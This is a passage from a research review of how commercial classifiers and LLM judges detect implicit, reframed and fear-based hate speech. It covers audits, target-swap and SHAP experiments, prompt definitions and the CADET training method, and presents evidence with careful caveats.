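Every service missed a larger share of hateful posts in the two implicit sets than in either explicit set. Google missed relatively few, but only because it flagged so many posts. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen posts about Jewish people, half of which were hateful.

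Some of the misses come from the choice of threshold. Given a random pair of one hateful and one acceptable ToxiGen post, Perspective scores the hateful one higher about 83 percent of the time. At the threshold used, however, it missed three quarters of the hateful posts while wrongly flagging only 1 percent of the acceptable ones. On Civil Comments, which Perspective's developer released, the ranking figure was 97 percent rather than 83, so a developer's test on familiar data can overstate how well a service handles implicit attacks.

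The four datasets also differ in length, source and labelling, so implicitness may not account for the whole gap. Some labels may also be wrong. Two of the researchers read 1,086 supposed misses from ToxiGen and HateXplain, judged some of the posts not to be hateful, and were unsure about others. Together, these posts made up from 19 percent of the misses for Microsoft to 30 percent for OpenAI, and some of them may have been correct decisions.

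Researchers who study hate speech detection often give implicit attacks little attention. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a systematic review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025. Only 17 of the studies (30.4 percent) fully addressed implicit hate speech, and 35.7 percent fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. These figures describe what researchers studied, not how well their systems worked, but they do mean that a classifier's published accuracy may be a poor guide to how well it detects calmly worded attacks.

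### Swapping and masking the group's name

The higher error rates on implicit hate could have causes other than missing identity terms. Two further experiments in the audit give more direct evidence on whether the missing terms are responsible.

One study used target swaps, replacing a word for a dominant group with a word for a marginalised one and comparing the scores. It built 25,738 sentence pairs from templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. For most marginalised groups, the sentence scored higher than it did with the dominant group, though often only slightly. The word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24, while sentences about Latino groups often scored lower than the same sentences about white people.

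The differences were generally larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. Scores cannot rise above 1, so a name adds little to the score of a sentence that already contains an insult. Amazon's service, for example, gave higher scores to harmless sentences about Muslims and Jews, but the effect disappeared in hateful sentences. The invented model above behaves the same way.

The other experiment used SHAP, a method for estimating how much each word contributes to a score. It hides different combinations of words and records how the score changes. For a post of *n* words, the contribution of word *i* is

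φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

where *S* is a set of the other words left visible, *f* is the score, and the sum covers every possible set. The factorials weight the sets so that the result is an average over every order in which the words could be revealed.

Suppose the post is "[GROUP] cheat". The service returns 0.1 with both words hidden, 0.5 with only the group's name visible, 0.3 with only "cheat" visible, and 0.8 for the full post. Revealing the name adds 0.4 if it is revealed first and 0.5 if it is revealed second, so its contribution is the average, 0.45. The contribution of "cheat", calculated the same way, is 0.25, and the two contributions add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

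SHAP needs many queries, so Hartmann and his co-authors applied it only to the services' errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain. In harmless posts the services flagged, words such as "gay", "muslim" and "jews" were among the largest contributors to the score. For Google, 26 of the 50 most influential groups of similar words were identity terms. In attacks the services missed, positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" often lowered the score.

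The researchers also sorted a sample of errors by apparent cause. Neutral sentences that mentioned an identity made up 6 percent of Perspective's wrongful flags and 27 percent of Microsoft's. Among the misses, 19 to 28 percent involved implicit hate, depending on the service, and 8 to 15 percent referred to the target by a substitute term that the service apparently did not recognise. Assigning causes takes judgment, and the two coders agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.6).

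This is good evidence that a group's name can cause a service to flag a post wrongly, because hiding the name lowered the same post's score. The evidence that a missing name causes services to miss attacks is weaker. Showing that would have required removing the name from attacks the services had caught, but the researchers ran SHAP only on errors. The closest evidence comes from posts that used substitute terms, though those posts may also have lacked insults or other familiar signs of hate.

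### Newer detectors and the HateBench rerun

The audit ran from March to August 2024. OpenAI's model dated from March 2023 and Google's from August 2023, while the other three companies gave no date. OpenAI has since deprecated its model in favour of omni-moderation, and Perspective is about to close. A provider can also update the model behind a service without changing its name, so the table above records performance in 2024 and is not a guide to which service to choose now.

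Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, tested omni-moderation alongside eight other detectors, including the OpenAI model that it replaced. They reran HateBench, a 2025 benchmark for which language models had written hateful and harmless statements about 34 identity groups. The main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

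F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

OpenAI's omni-moderation scored 0.838 overall on the original, human-labelled posts, the same as its predecessor. TweetHate, a freely available classifier, scored highest at 0.844.

All the detectors did worse on a separate set of posts written by people. Omni-moderation scored 0.520, Perspective 0.484 and TweetHate 0.663. Testing framings only on machine-written posts may therefore overstate how well a detector would handle posts on a real platform.

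F1 also depends on the share of posts that are hateful, which makes some comparisons misleading. Omni-moderation scored 0.941 on posts by GPT-3.5, of which 72 percent were hateful, and 0.658 on posts by GPT-4, of which 30 percent were hateful. A detector that flagged everything would score 0.84 on the first group and 0.46 on the second, so the mix of posts, rather than GPT-4's greater capability, could explain much of the gap. This is another reason to give every framing in a test the same share of violating posts.

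Reliance on identity words also appeared in the rerun. Most detectors wrongly flagged many harmless posts containing the word "gay", including one from someone who was glad to be gay. Becker and colleagues report that Perspective flagged 508 harmless posts about gay people and only 87 hateful ones. The exact counts are doubtful, because their total of 595 exceeds the 486 responses that the rerun generated for each identity group. The pattern also disappeared when the researchers went back to the original study's results, and they attributed it to their own choice of thresholds. A tester should therefore report how many harmless posts about each group a system flags at the threshold the platform uses.

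The rerun also included a new set of posts, on which omni-moderation scored best on every measure. GPT-5-mini had labelled that set, and Becker and his co-authors suspect that omni-moderation did so well because both are OpenAI models. In a sample of 900 responses, GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels 87.6 percent of the time. It marked 58 harmless posts as hateful and 19 hateful posts as harmless. If an automatic labeller has the same weaknesses as the system being tested, the test will miss some of the system's errors.

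Research listed by the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) compared trained classifiers with prompted LLMs in eight languages other than English. The classifiers did better on most collections of real posts, but the LLMs generalised better to functional tests like HateCheck. One would expect this if classifiers partly learn regularities of their own datasets, such as which names go with hateful labels.

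### Fear speech names the group but avoids insults

Fear speech presents a group as a threat, often in a restrained tone. It usually names its target but leaves out slurs and insults, so it can help show whether a classifier misses hostile text because identity terms are missing or because abusive words are.

The first large study of fear speech looked at Indian politics on WhatsApp. For *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021), Saha, Garimella and colleagues collected 2.7 million messages from more than 5,000 public groups between August 2018 and August 2019. Annotators labelled 4,782 different messages containing a word associated with Muslims and judged 1,142 of them to be fear speech. Many of these used real or invented history to suggest that Muslims would take over the country.

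Perspective gave the fear speech an average toxicity score of 0.48, compared with 0.57 for 155 hateful posts about Muslims from another dataset. The fear speech included terms for its target group, so missing identity terms cannot explain its lower scores. A lack of insults is a more likely reason.

Message length may also have contributed. The fear speech messages averaged 500 words, so if Perspective's 501-character limit already applied in 2021, the service scored only the opening of many of them.

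An existing hate speech detector did badly on the same data, with a macro-F1 of 0.49. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, fear speech and everything else. Labelling every message as not fear speech would have scored about 0.43. A simple list of hateful words did slightly better than the detector, at 0.53. Neither tool was designed to find fear speech, so these scores show that hate detectors are poor substitutes for a fear speech detector, but they don't measure how well the tools detect hate speech.

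For *On the rise of fear speech in online social media*, Saha, Garimella and colleagues (2023) had about 10,000 posts from Gab, a lightly moderated social network, labelled as fear speech, hate speech, both or normal. Perspective's average score was 0.69 for hate speech, 0.51 for fear speech and 0.47 for normal posts. Because the averages for fear speech and normal posts were so close, a threshold low enough to catch most fear speech would probably also flag a large share of normal posts.

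The normal posts may have scored unusually high because the researchers chose posts by keywords linked to hate or fear. A platform's ordinary posts would probably score lower on average, which would make fear speech easier to separate from them. Posts that discuss the same groups without attacking them are a harder comparison and a more relevant one for testing framing.

Training a model on fear speech helped only to a degree. The researchers' BERT-based classifier, trained on the labelled Gab posts, reached a macro-F1 of 0.63 across the labels. Their annotators also disagreed often (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.30), so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as fear speech, which a better model cannot resolve.

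The most common topics in the fear speech resemble the framings in the running example. They include immigrants taking jobs, immigrants manipulating elections, violence by Muslims, and immigration destroying the local culture. The published toxicity averages combine these topics. Separate averages would show whether posts about jobs score lower than posts about violence, although the posts would still differ in target and wording.

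Missing such posts could have real consequences. A group of 179 active Gab users who never posted fear or hate speech themselves, but followed people who did, saw slightly less fear speech than hate speech yet reposted the fear speech almost four times as often. In a separate survey, a majority of participants found the fear speech more believable for 69 of 100 pairs of posts.

The same article offers weaker evidence about moderation on Twitter. Saha and colleagues' classifier marked about 400,000 of 4.1 million tweets from 2016 to 2022 as fear speech and 31,000 as hate speech. They interpret the low hate speech count as a sign that Twitter was removing hate speech. But they collected the tweets by searching for keywords from the fear speech topics, which would produce more fear speech than hate speech on any platform. Some of the fear speech may also have complied with Twitter's rules.

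There appears to be no newer test of commercial services on fear speech. Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner (2026), in *From Emotion to Expression*, reviewed definitions and datasets but tested no detectors. They found only three works that explicitly study fear speech. They found 37 datasets, ten of them about immigration, when they widened the search to related subjects such as propaganda and framing. Only 13 of the 37 came with annotation guidelines, and 21 had a working download link. Researchers could reuse some of this material for a retest, but would first have to check that the labels mean the same thing.

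Shankaran and colleagues also point out that fear speech need not be hostile to a protected group. Warnings about smoking or drunk driving are also meant to frighten people. A platform that replaced its hate detector with a fear detector would flag many of these warnings, as well as ordinary news about crime.

### What to expect for cost, security and fraud framings

These results imply that a trained classifier will probably give a post a lower score if a campaign removes both the group's name and the words for faith or ethnicity. If the name stays and only the stated reason for hostility changes, the score should fall less, because the name still raises it. A version that gives identity as the reason may still score highest, because it contains extra words such as "Muslim" or "mosque".

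Judging by the fear speech studies, however, calm attacks will often score close to acceptable posts even when they name the group. Those studies compare restrained posts with insulting ones, whereas all four versions of the running example are restrained. A classifier might therefore miss the identity version almost as often as the cost version, and show little excess error for any framing.

The running example also ends with a demand that people be removed, which may make it easier to catch than much fear speech. On Gab, calls to deport illegal immigrants were one of the main topics of hate speech, not fear speech. A post that only describes a burden and leaves the conclusion to the reader would be harder to catch, and under many policies it would be unclear whether it breaks the rules.

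Among the non-identity framings, the cost framing may be the hardest for a classifier to detect, since people can complain about spending without hostile vocabulary. Complaints about public services also often mention health, and in the SHAP results "health" was one of the words that lowered OpenAI's and Microsoft's scores on attacks they missed. But "tax" contributed most to Google's wrongful flags on HateXplain, so economic words do not always lower a score.

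Security posts are more likely to contain words that classifiers associate with harm. "Kill", "weapon", "violence" and "terrorist" each contributed to wrongful flags by at least one service. A system may therefore catch more attacks framed around security but also flag more police reports and news about terrorism. Security wording could also make some attacks harder to catch, because "protect" was among the words that lowered Perspective's scores on attacks it missed.

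A post accusing people of fraud may score higher if it uses a blunt word such as "cheat", much as it would if it used an insult. "Traitor", which also attacks a person's character, contributed to wrongful flags by OpenAI's service. A fraud accusation phrased as a statement about false claims or forged documents might not raise the score. The audit's word lists are averages over many unrelated posts, so they can help testers choose wordings to include but can't show which framing a service will miss most.

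Predictions for migrants are even less certain because the audit's eight groups, defined by race, religion, gender, sexuality or disability, did not include migrants or refugees. Classifiers may also respond differently to different nationalities, because a name raises scores only if it often appeared in hateful training posts. The training data for a model built before 2022 may have contained few attacks on Ukrainians, so their name might have added little to a post's score. An otherwise identical attack on Syrians could then have scored higher, and a researcher comparing campaigns against the two groups could have mistaken that difference for an effect of framing.

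## How language models used as judges respond to a change of framing

Unlike a classifier, an LLM judge can miss a reframed attack by treating the post as being about something the moderation policy doesn't cover. For example, it may treat hostility towards a group as a personal quarrel or an opinion on immigration policy. The experiments closest to a framing test change the group's name, the context around a post, the tone of the argument or the policy in the prompt.

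### The same sentence about seven groups

The best controlled of these experiments is a target swap. On 24 and 25 September 2026, Wang and Song prompted four LLMs to classify each HateCheck post as hate speech or not, with a confidence score and a brief reason. The prompt contained no policy, so the classifications depended on each model's default notion of hate speech.

In the table, excess misses are in percentage points and compare each group with the other six on the same hateful sentences.

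| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates where the verdict depended on the group | Excess misses, women | Excess misses, immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | +4.4 | +0.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | +8.3 | +2.9 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | +0.6 | −0.2 |

The gap for women is statistically distinguishable from zero in the first three models, and the gap for immigrants only in Hy4. Balanced accuracy does not show either gap. Hy4 and MiniMax differ by less than one point in balanced accuracy, but Hy4 changed its verdict when the group changed about twelve times as often as MiniMax did.

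MiniMax was the most consistent model but the least accurate. It wrongly flagged 27 of 173 posts that quoted hateful remarks to challenge them. The rebuttals in a framing test also repeat an accusation to reject it, so a judge like this could do well on the attacks but wrongly flag the rebuttals.

Hy4 missed 30 templates when they were about women but classified them correctly for other groups. In 22 of these, its explanation for the version about women described the hostility as personal or as not targeting a group, while its explanation for another version cited the group's protected status. It interpreted "women like you" as one person and "trans people like you" as a group.

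That distinction is somewhat reasonable, because "that woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, while "that trans person" draws attention to a trait. But Hy4 also missed insults aimed at women in general, which can't be read as remarks about one person.

Naming a group caused fewer wrongful flags in these models than audits of commercial classifiers suggest. GLM flagged 10.4 percent of the acceptable posts about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. But eight of the 13 posts about Black people that it wrongly flagged used reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On matched sentences, the rate for Black people was only 3.6 points higher.

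All four models misjudged the same 26 posts, compared with about three expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of these posts, the models flagged abuse of an individual or of an unprotected target, which HateCheck labels acceptable. A majority vote among the four would repeat all 26 errors. Confidence scores would not reliably reveal errors either, since MiniMax reported at least 0.9 confidence in 84 percent of its mistaken judgments.

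### When a model treats hostility to immigrants as politics

Hy4 classified 15 templates correctly for other groups but missed them when they were about immigrants. In one missed post, the writer claimed that allowing any more immigrants into government would ruin the country. Hy4 labeled this legitimate political commentary on immigration policy.

The sentence is about who may hold public office, not who may enter the country, and it objects to people because of the group they belong to. But "immigrants" also names a policy issue, which is much less true of "Muslims" or "disabled people", so putting "immigrants" into the template changes the topic as well as the target. This is the closest case in the audit to framing substitution, because the hostile conclusion stays the same, the sentence gains a political topic, and the model allows it.

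One example can't show how often this happens. Wang and Song counted reasons that denied there was an attack on a group or treated the attack as personal. They found the contrast in 9 of the 15 templates, but they did not count appeals to politics separately. The correct verdict also depends on the policy. Meta's rules allow calls to exclude migrants, so a judge applying those rules could be right to leave this sentence up.

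The cost version of the running example seems the most likely of the four to be misread this way, because public spending is a political subject regardless of who receives the money. A judge that treats "[GROUP] use up public money. They should be removed" as a comment on the budget misses the call for removal in the second sentence. Testers could check whether the word "migrants" contributes to such errors by writing each template once about migrants and once about a nationality, then testing both versions under a policy that protects both groups.

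### The opposite error in German comments on immigration

In a newer study of real immigration content, LLMs made the opposite mistake and treated political comments as hostility. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) collected comments posted under the TikTok videos of six German parties between January 2024 and September 2025 for *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of them for hostility to immigrants, and the researchers compared their labels with those of GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-122B, a large open-weight model.

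The researchers tested GPT-5.2 with two prompts. One asked for a verdict in a single step, while the other asked first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed the group negatively. The crowd workers had answered the same two questions. The table gives the share of comments labelled hostile in five of the 22 themes the researchers identified.

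| Theme | Comments | Crowd workers | GPT-5.2, one question | GPT-5.2, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare and economic competition | 293 | 33% | 62% | 34% |
| Ukraine and Ukrainians | 168 | 64% | 61% | 61% |
| Criminal violence and public safety | 66 | 44% | 65% | 48% |
| Border control | 51 | 33% | 78% | 82% |
| Islam and Islamization | 38 | 66% | 87% | 63% |

With one question, GPT-5.2 labelled nearly twice as many welfare comments hostile as the crowd workers did. It flagged many ordinary complaints, so a test built only from hostile posts would have overstated how well it detects the cost framing.

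Hakimi and colleagues credit the improvement to splitting the prompt into two questions, which made the model consider the target and the hostility separately. But the prompts also differed in what they counted as hostile. The one-question prompt included opposition to "immigration policies", while the second question of the two-question prompt asked how the comment portrayed people. GPT-5.2 may have followed the broader definition in the one-question prompt. Researchers would have to use the same definition in both prompts to separate the two explanations.

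A matching average can also hide errors on individual comments. For comments about Islam, the two-question prompt brought the model's overall flagging rate close to the crowd workers' rate, but its agreement with them on individual comments fell from 68 to 50 percent.

Both models still had trouble with comments about border control under both prompts. Many of those that GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged criticised politicians for opening the border in 2015. The instructions listed demands for stricter borders as a sign of hostility, which may have encouraged the error, but crowd workers given the same instructions flagged far fewer comments.

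Qwen3.5 flagged comments more often than GPT-5.2. Even with two questions, it labelled 49 percent of the welfare comments hostile. An expert who independently checked 120 comments agreed with the crowd majority on 88 percent and with Qwen3.5 on 76 percent. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, the model labelled the comment hostile and the expert did not. The expert noted two recurring causes: the model misclassified restrictive policy views as contempt, and it treated vague comments as being about immigrants.

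The human labels are unreliable on some themes. Pairs of crowd workers agreed on only 56 percent of the comments about violent crime and 61 percent of those about borders, compared with 73 percent for welfare. These figures are rough, because only 16 crime comments and 13 border comments had several labels. Human disagreement alone is unlikely to explain the large gap for border control, but it could easily explain the few points that remain for crime.

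The themes also differ from framings in a controlled test, because comments about welfare and comments about Islam may have different targets and make different demands. The study does show that the same model, reading the same comments, can go from flagging far too many on one theme to flagging about the right number when its prompt changes. Hy4's leniency towards immigrants and GPT-5.2's severity on welfare may therefore be due as much to their prompts as to the models themselves.

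### A political introduction to harmless comments

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, changing the apparent topic of each comment but not its text. They took 5,000 harmless comments from news sites and put a short introduction before each, such as "In a discussion about politics, a politician commented". The neutral version used "something" and "someone" instead. Three models rated the toxicity of every comment with every introduction, and the researchers counted ratings above a fixed threshold as wrongful flags.

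| Topic and speaker in the introduction | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something, someone | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| Politics, a politician | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| Workplace, a colleague | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| Politics, a Democrat | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| Politics, a Republican | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

The introduction describing a politician in a political discussion led to 13 more wrongful flags from GPT-4, 45 more from GPT-3.5 and 30 more from Llama-3.1 than the neutral introduction did. Each increase was more than twice its standard error. Since the comments were identical, the introduction must have caused the difference.

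It is less clear that the topic caused the difference, because the introductions also changed the speaker. GPT-3.5 flagged 68 comments from a Democrat and 107 from a Republican, although both were introduced as taking part in a discussion about politics. GPT-4 flagged no more comments from a Democrat than from "someone", so the word "politics" alone did not make that model flag more.

The experiment is good evidence that context unrelated to a comment's content can change a verdict, but weak evidence about framing substitution, which changes the reason a post gives. The introductions sat outside the post and gave no reason for anything, and none concerned cost, security or fraud. All the comments were harmless, so the experiment can't show whether a political introduction would help a real attack get through.

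The political cue made these models more likely to flag a comment, while a political reading made Hy4 less likely to flag one. These findings are compatible because the models were asked different questions. Political argument is often rude, which could raise a toxicity rating, but a model asked about hate speech may treat politics as a reason to allow the post.

### Calm arguments for a hostile conclusion

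Su and colleagues measured how often LLMs recognise a hostile conclusion when it is argued calmly. Their benchmark changes the tone and the argument together, as explained earlier, and their main results cover only hateful posts. The table gives the percentage of these posts that each system flagged, and the last row gives the percentage in which annotators recognised a hostile position.

| System | Original hateful posts | Calm, group named | Calm, vaguer reference to the group | Calm, hostility also vaguer |
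|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-mini | 92 | 70 | 49 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83 | 36 | 18 | 25 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79 | 49 | 29 | 11 |
| Gemma3-4B | 97 | 74 | 57 | 42 |
| ShieldGemma-2B (safety model) | 82 | 61 | 37 | 11 |
| LlamaGuard3-1B (safety model) | 71 | 17 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B (safety model) | 58 | 28 | 71 | 42 |
| HateBERT, IMSyPP version (classifier) | 78 | 38 | 30 | 17 |
| Annotators | – | 85 | 76 | 64 |

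GPT5-mini flagged 70 percent of the calm posts that named the group, but human annotators recognised only 85 percent of those posts as hostile, so the model's real shortfall could be about 15 percentage points rather than 30. DeepSeek-V3.1 and LlamaGuard3 fell so far below the annotators that unclear posts cannot be the main reason for their misses.

Models built for safety did not do better than general-purpose ones. Gemma3-4B flagged more posts than ShieldGemma-2B in every column, although it may also flag more harmless posts, which the table would not show. Qwen3Guard flagged more posts when the reference to the group became vaguer, and it flagged more of these than of the openly hateful originals. The researchers suggest that it is sensitive to coded references.

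Detection was weakest for attacks involving politics or social class. The researchers note that hostility in these areas often takes the form of a policy proposal and resembles legitimate debate. The cost version of the running example would be harder to detect for the same reason.

Su and colleagues tested why the models missed calm posts by adding the unstated step in the argument, such as a sentence asserting that the group harms the community. Qwen3-4B's detection rate on the vaguest posts rose from 23 to 92 percent. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise hostility but fail to infer the missing step. However, the added sentence is openly hostile, so a model could flag it without following the argument. Adding an equally explicit but friendly step to acceptable posts would test whether the models had understood the reasoning.

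### What a definition in the prompt changes

A clear definition should help if a judge misclassifies an attack because it applies the term "hate speech" too narrowly. Wang and Song tried this by adding HateCheck's definition to their prompt. It defines hate speech as abuse of a protected group, or of its members for belonging to that group, and lists sex among the protected characteristics.

Hy4's excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. GLM's figure barely changed. Wang and Song conclude that the definition did not narrow the gap. However, the intervals for both Hy4 and DeepSeek include a reduction of about four points, so a modest benefit is possible.

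A definition that lists sex could have closed the gap only if the models had not known that women were protected. Their stated reasons suggest instead that they did not see the post as an attack on women. The definition may even support that reading, because it covers abuse of individuals only when it is motivated by their membership of a group. DeepSeek cited this condition when it decided that a threat to kill "that woman" was not hate speech, but it classified the same threat as hate speech for all six other groups.

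For immigrants, the definition raised Hy4's excess misses from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and the model stopped flagging 13 posts it had previously caught, on the ground that immigrants were not listed.

Wang and Song count these as errors because HateCheck labels the posts hateful. But the model applied the definition as written, which is what a platform would want from a judge meant to follow its policy. The errors arise because the definition does not match the benchmark's labels. Policy writers can avoid this mismatch by naming every group they intend to protect, including migrants and refugees.

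Chance and Chang studied the effect of including definitions in the prompt in a harder case, reclaimed slurs. They used 300 posts containing one of three slurs, each labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. Agreement between the systems and the community was low, with a kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59 percent of the time, and only two systems did better, both with definitions in the prompt.

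The researchers compared a basic prompt with one that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. Their results differ by system.

| System | Effect of adding definitions or an amended policy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Omni-Moderation | Better at identifying reclaimed use |
| ShieldGemma | Better, with lower violation scores for both kinds of use |
| Llama 3, WildChat | Worse |
| LlamaGuard 3, WildGuard | Not compared, because their output format does not vary with the prompt |

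Adding a sentence stating that reclaimed language does not violate the policy lowered ShieldGemma's average violation score by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests that the model applied the exception to some extent, but it also became more likely to miss real attacks. An exception for political debate could similarly lower scores for both complaints about a budget and attacks framed as such complaints.

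Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it. Words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", became common in the models' explanations. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became one of the most characteristic terms in explanations of why a use was derogatory. But the verdicts changed too, and the researchers had no common scale for comparing a change in wording with a change in verdict.

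The definitions may also not account for all of the improvements. Unlike the basic prompt, the longer prompt told the models to assume that the writer belonged to the group, which can be enough to decide how a reclaimed slur should be judged. The results for Omni-Moderation need particular caution because the audit describes it as a scoring service but also reports written reasons from it.

A different approach is to compare a model's verdicts with and without a policy. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, asked two small open-weight models to sort 500 tweets with no policy, then repeated the task with a lenient policy and a strict one. Their measure is

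override success = verdicts that changed / verdicts in conflict with the new policy

Llama-3.1-8B changed 51 percent of the verdicts counted as conflicts under the lenient policy and 48 percent under the strict one. Mistral-7B changed 73 percent under the lenient policy and 58 percent under the strict one. Barreto and colleagues interpret the unchanged verdicts as resistance left over from the models' earlier training.

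That probably overstates the resistance. For the strict policy, they counted a tweet as a conflict whenever a model had first allowed it, even if the strict policy would also allow it. Llama had allowed 127 tweets, and the published rates imply that human labelers had marked 99 of these as neither hateful nor offensive, so leaving most of them up was correct.

To test whether a judge follows a policy, a tester can first run it without the policy to find its default verdicts, then count only the posts for which the policy requires a different verdict. In the running example, comparing the judge's verdicts with and without the policy would show whether it allows the cost version because of the policy or would have allowed it anyway.

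### How far to trust the reasons a model gives

The explanations a judge gives for flagging the identity version of a post and passing the fraud version may have played no part in its decision, even when they seem to account for it exactly.

The order of the output is one reason to doubt that the explanations show how the models chose their labels. Wang and Song, and also Chance and Chang, specified a format that put the label before the explanation. Unless a model reasons before it starts its answer, an explanation written after the label cannot have influenced the label. Liu and colleagues' finding that training on correct labels led models to fit their rationales to the verdict is another reason for doubt.

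Models' explanations can also be too general to distinguish one decision from another. In the reclaimed-slur audit, different models gave very similar reasons even when they reached different verdicts. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT why it had flagged harmless comments, it gave stock phrases about belittling or insulting someone. However, their prompt asked the model to explain why the comment was toxic, which called for a justification whether or not a good one existed.

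Comparing explanations for sentences that differ only in the group they name is more informative. When Hy4 missed a template about women, it described the hostility as personal 73 percent of the time, compared with only 4 percent for the versions about other groups that it classified correctly. The difference must therefore come from how the model handled the group's name. The researchers identified these reasons by searching for set phrases, which could misclassify some of them but is unlikely to produce so large a gap.

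Even a consistent pattern shows only a model's stated reasons, which can be tested by changing the factors they refer to. Hy4's explanation that the definition did not list immigrants is reasonably well supported, because the model had flagged those 13 posts before the definition was added. A stronger test would be to add immigrants to the list and check whether the flags return. DeepSeek's explanation that a threat was aimed at an individual fails, because the model flagged the threats against the other groups, which were also aimed at individuals.

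The same check works for framings. Suppose a judge passes the fraud version and gives the reason that "the post concerns law enforcement". The tester can keep the accusation and add a sentence stating that no crime or investigation is involved. If the judge still passes the post, the stated reason was probably not why it passed the original. If it now flags the post, this supports the stated reason. The tester should also add a neutral sentence of similar length to another copy, to check that the extra text alone did not change the verdict.

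### Which generations of models the evidence covers

These studies span several generations of LLMs. The topic-cue experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.1. The reclaimed-slur audit mostly used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Gemma 2, and the policy-override study used two small models of similar age. The tests of calm arguments included GPT5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 from 2025, and the German study used GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5.

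Only Wang and Song tested models that were current in autumn 2026. All four models came from Chinese companies, and at least three belong to fast, inexpensive product lines. These are realistic choices for a platform that has to check millions of posts, but the results may not hold for the most capable models available at the end of 2026, which none of these studies tested.

Newer models could well follow an argument better and miss fewer calm attacks, but they may still treat versions of the same attack differently. Researchers first reported the gap for women in 2021, in classifiers built on BERT, and five years later it was still present in LLMs that scored above 0.95 on the same benchmark.

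## Training and prompting systems to hold across framings

To make verdicts more consistent, developers can change how a model represents a post, give the model a few examples of a new kind of attack, split the verdict into smaller questions, or send different posts to different models.

Six studies from 2025 and 2026 tested these kinds of remedies, but none withheld a framing from the training data or prompts and then tested the system on it. The closest test used explicit attacks rewritten as implicit ones. Most of the other studies measured performance on a different dataset, where topics, targets and labelling rules change along with the arguments, so their gains are indirect evidence of how well the remedies work when only the framing changes.

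### Separating meaning from style

A classifier trained on openly abusive posts may learn to recognise little beyond open abuse. Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with CADET, a method described in *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*. They assume that four factors shape a hateful post: the writer's motivation, the target, the style (explicit or implicit) and the setting, such as the platform and its rules. The setting can influence the other three. For example, if a platform deletes slurs, its remaining hate speech will mostly be implicit.

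CADET uses RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to turn a post into a list of numbers. Small networks then derive a separate representation for each factor. During training, additional networks learn to predict the setting from the other three representations, and the model learns to make that difficult. The classifier that labels posts as hateful or not receives only the motivation representation.

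Training also flips the style from explicit to implicit, or the reverse, and penalises any change in the verdict:

penalty = [*C*(*m*) − *C*(*m*′)]²

Here *C* is the classifier's output, *m* is the motivation representation, and *m*′ is that representation after the flip. In the published equations, the flip leaves *m* unchanged, so the penalty would always be zero. The code presumably recalculates *m* after the flip.

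Zhao and colleagues trained CADET on explicit hate and tested it on implicit hate in four datasets. The table compares its F1 scores with those of an ordinary RoBERTa classifier and HateWATCH, an earlier method based on similar ideas.

| Dataset | CADET | HateWATCH | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| AbuseEval | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
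| DynaHate | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

RoBERTa's low score on AbuseEval came from flagging too many posts. It caught every hateful post, but only 14 percent of those it flagged were hateful.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from flipping the style. In one test, removing the style-flipping penalty lowered F1 from 0.99 to 0.75, but also removing six other parts of the training gave an F1 of 0.89. The parts therefore interact in ways that the experiment does not explain.

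For a more controlled test, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 1,000 explicit hateful tweets as implicit ones, keeping the target and the hostile message. They checked the results by hand and kept 375. CADET, trained only on explicit hate, scored 0.76 on these posts, compared with 0.68 for HateWATCH and 0.56 for HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on abusive Reddit comments.

This test contains only hateful posts, which is a common weakness. The researchers also generated harmless rewrites to check that the models were not flagging everything GPT-4 had rewritten, but they left these rewrites out of the scores. If the reported score is the F1 for hateful posts, 0.76 means that CADET caught about 61 percent of them.

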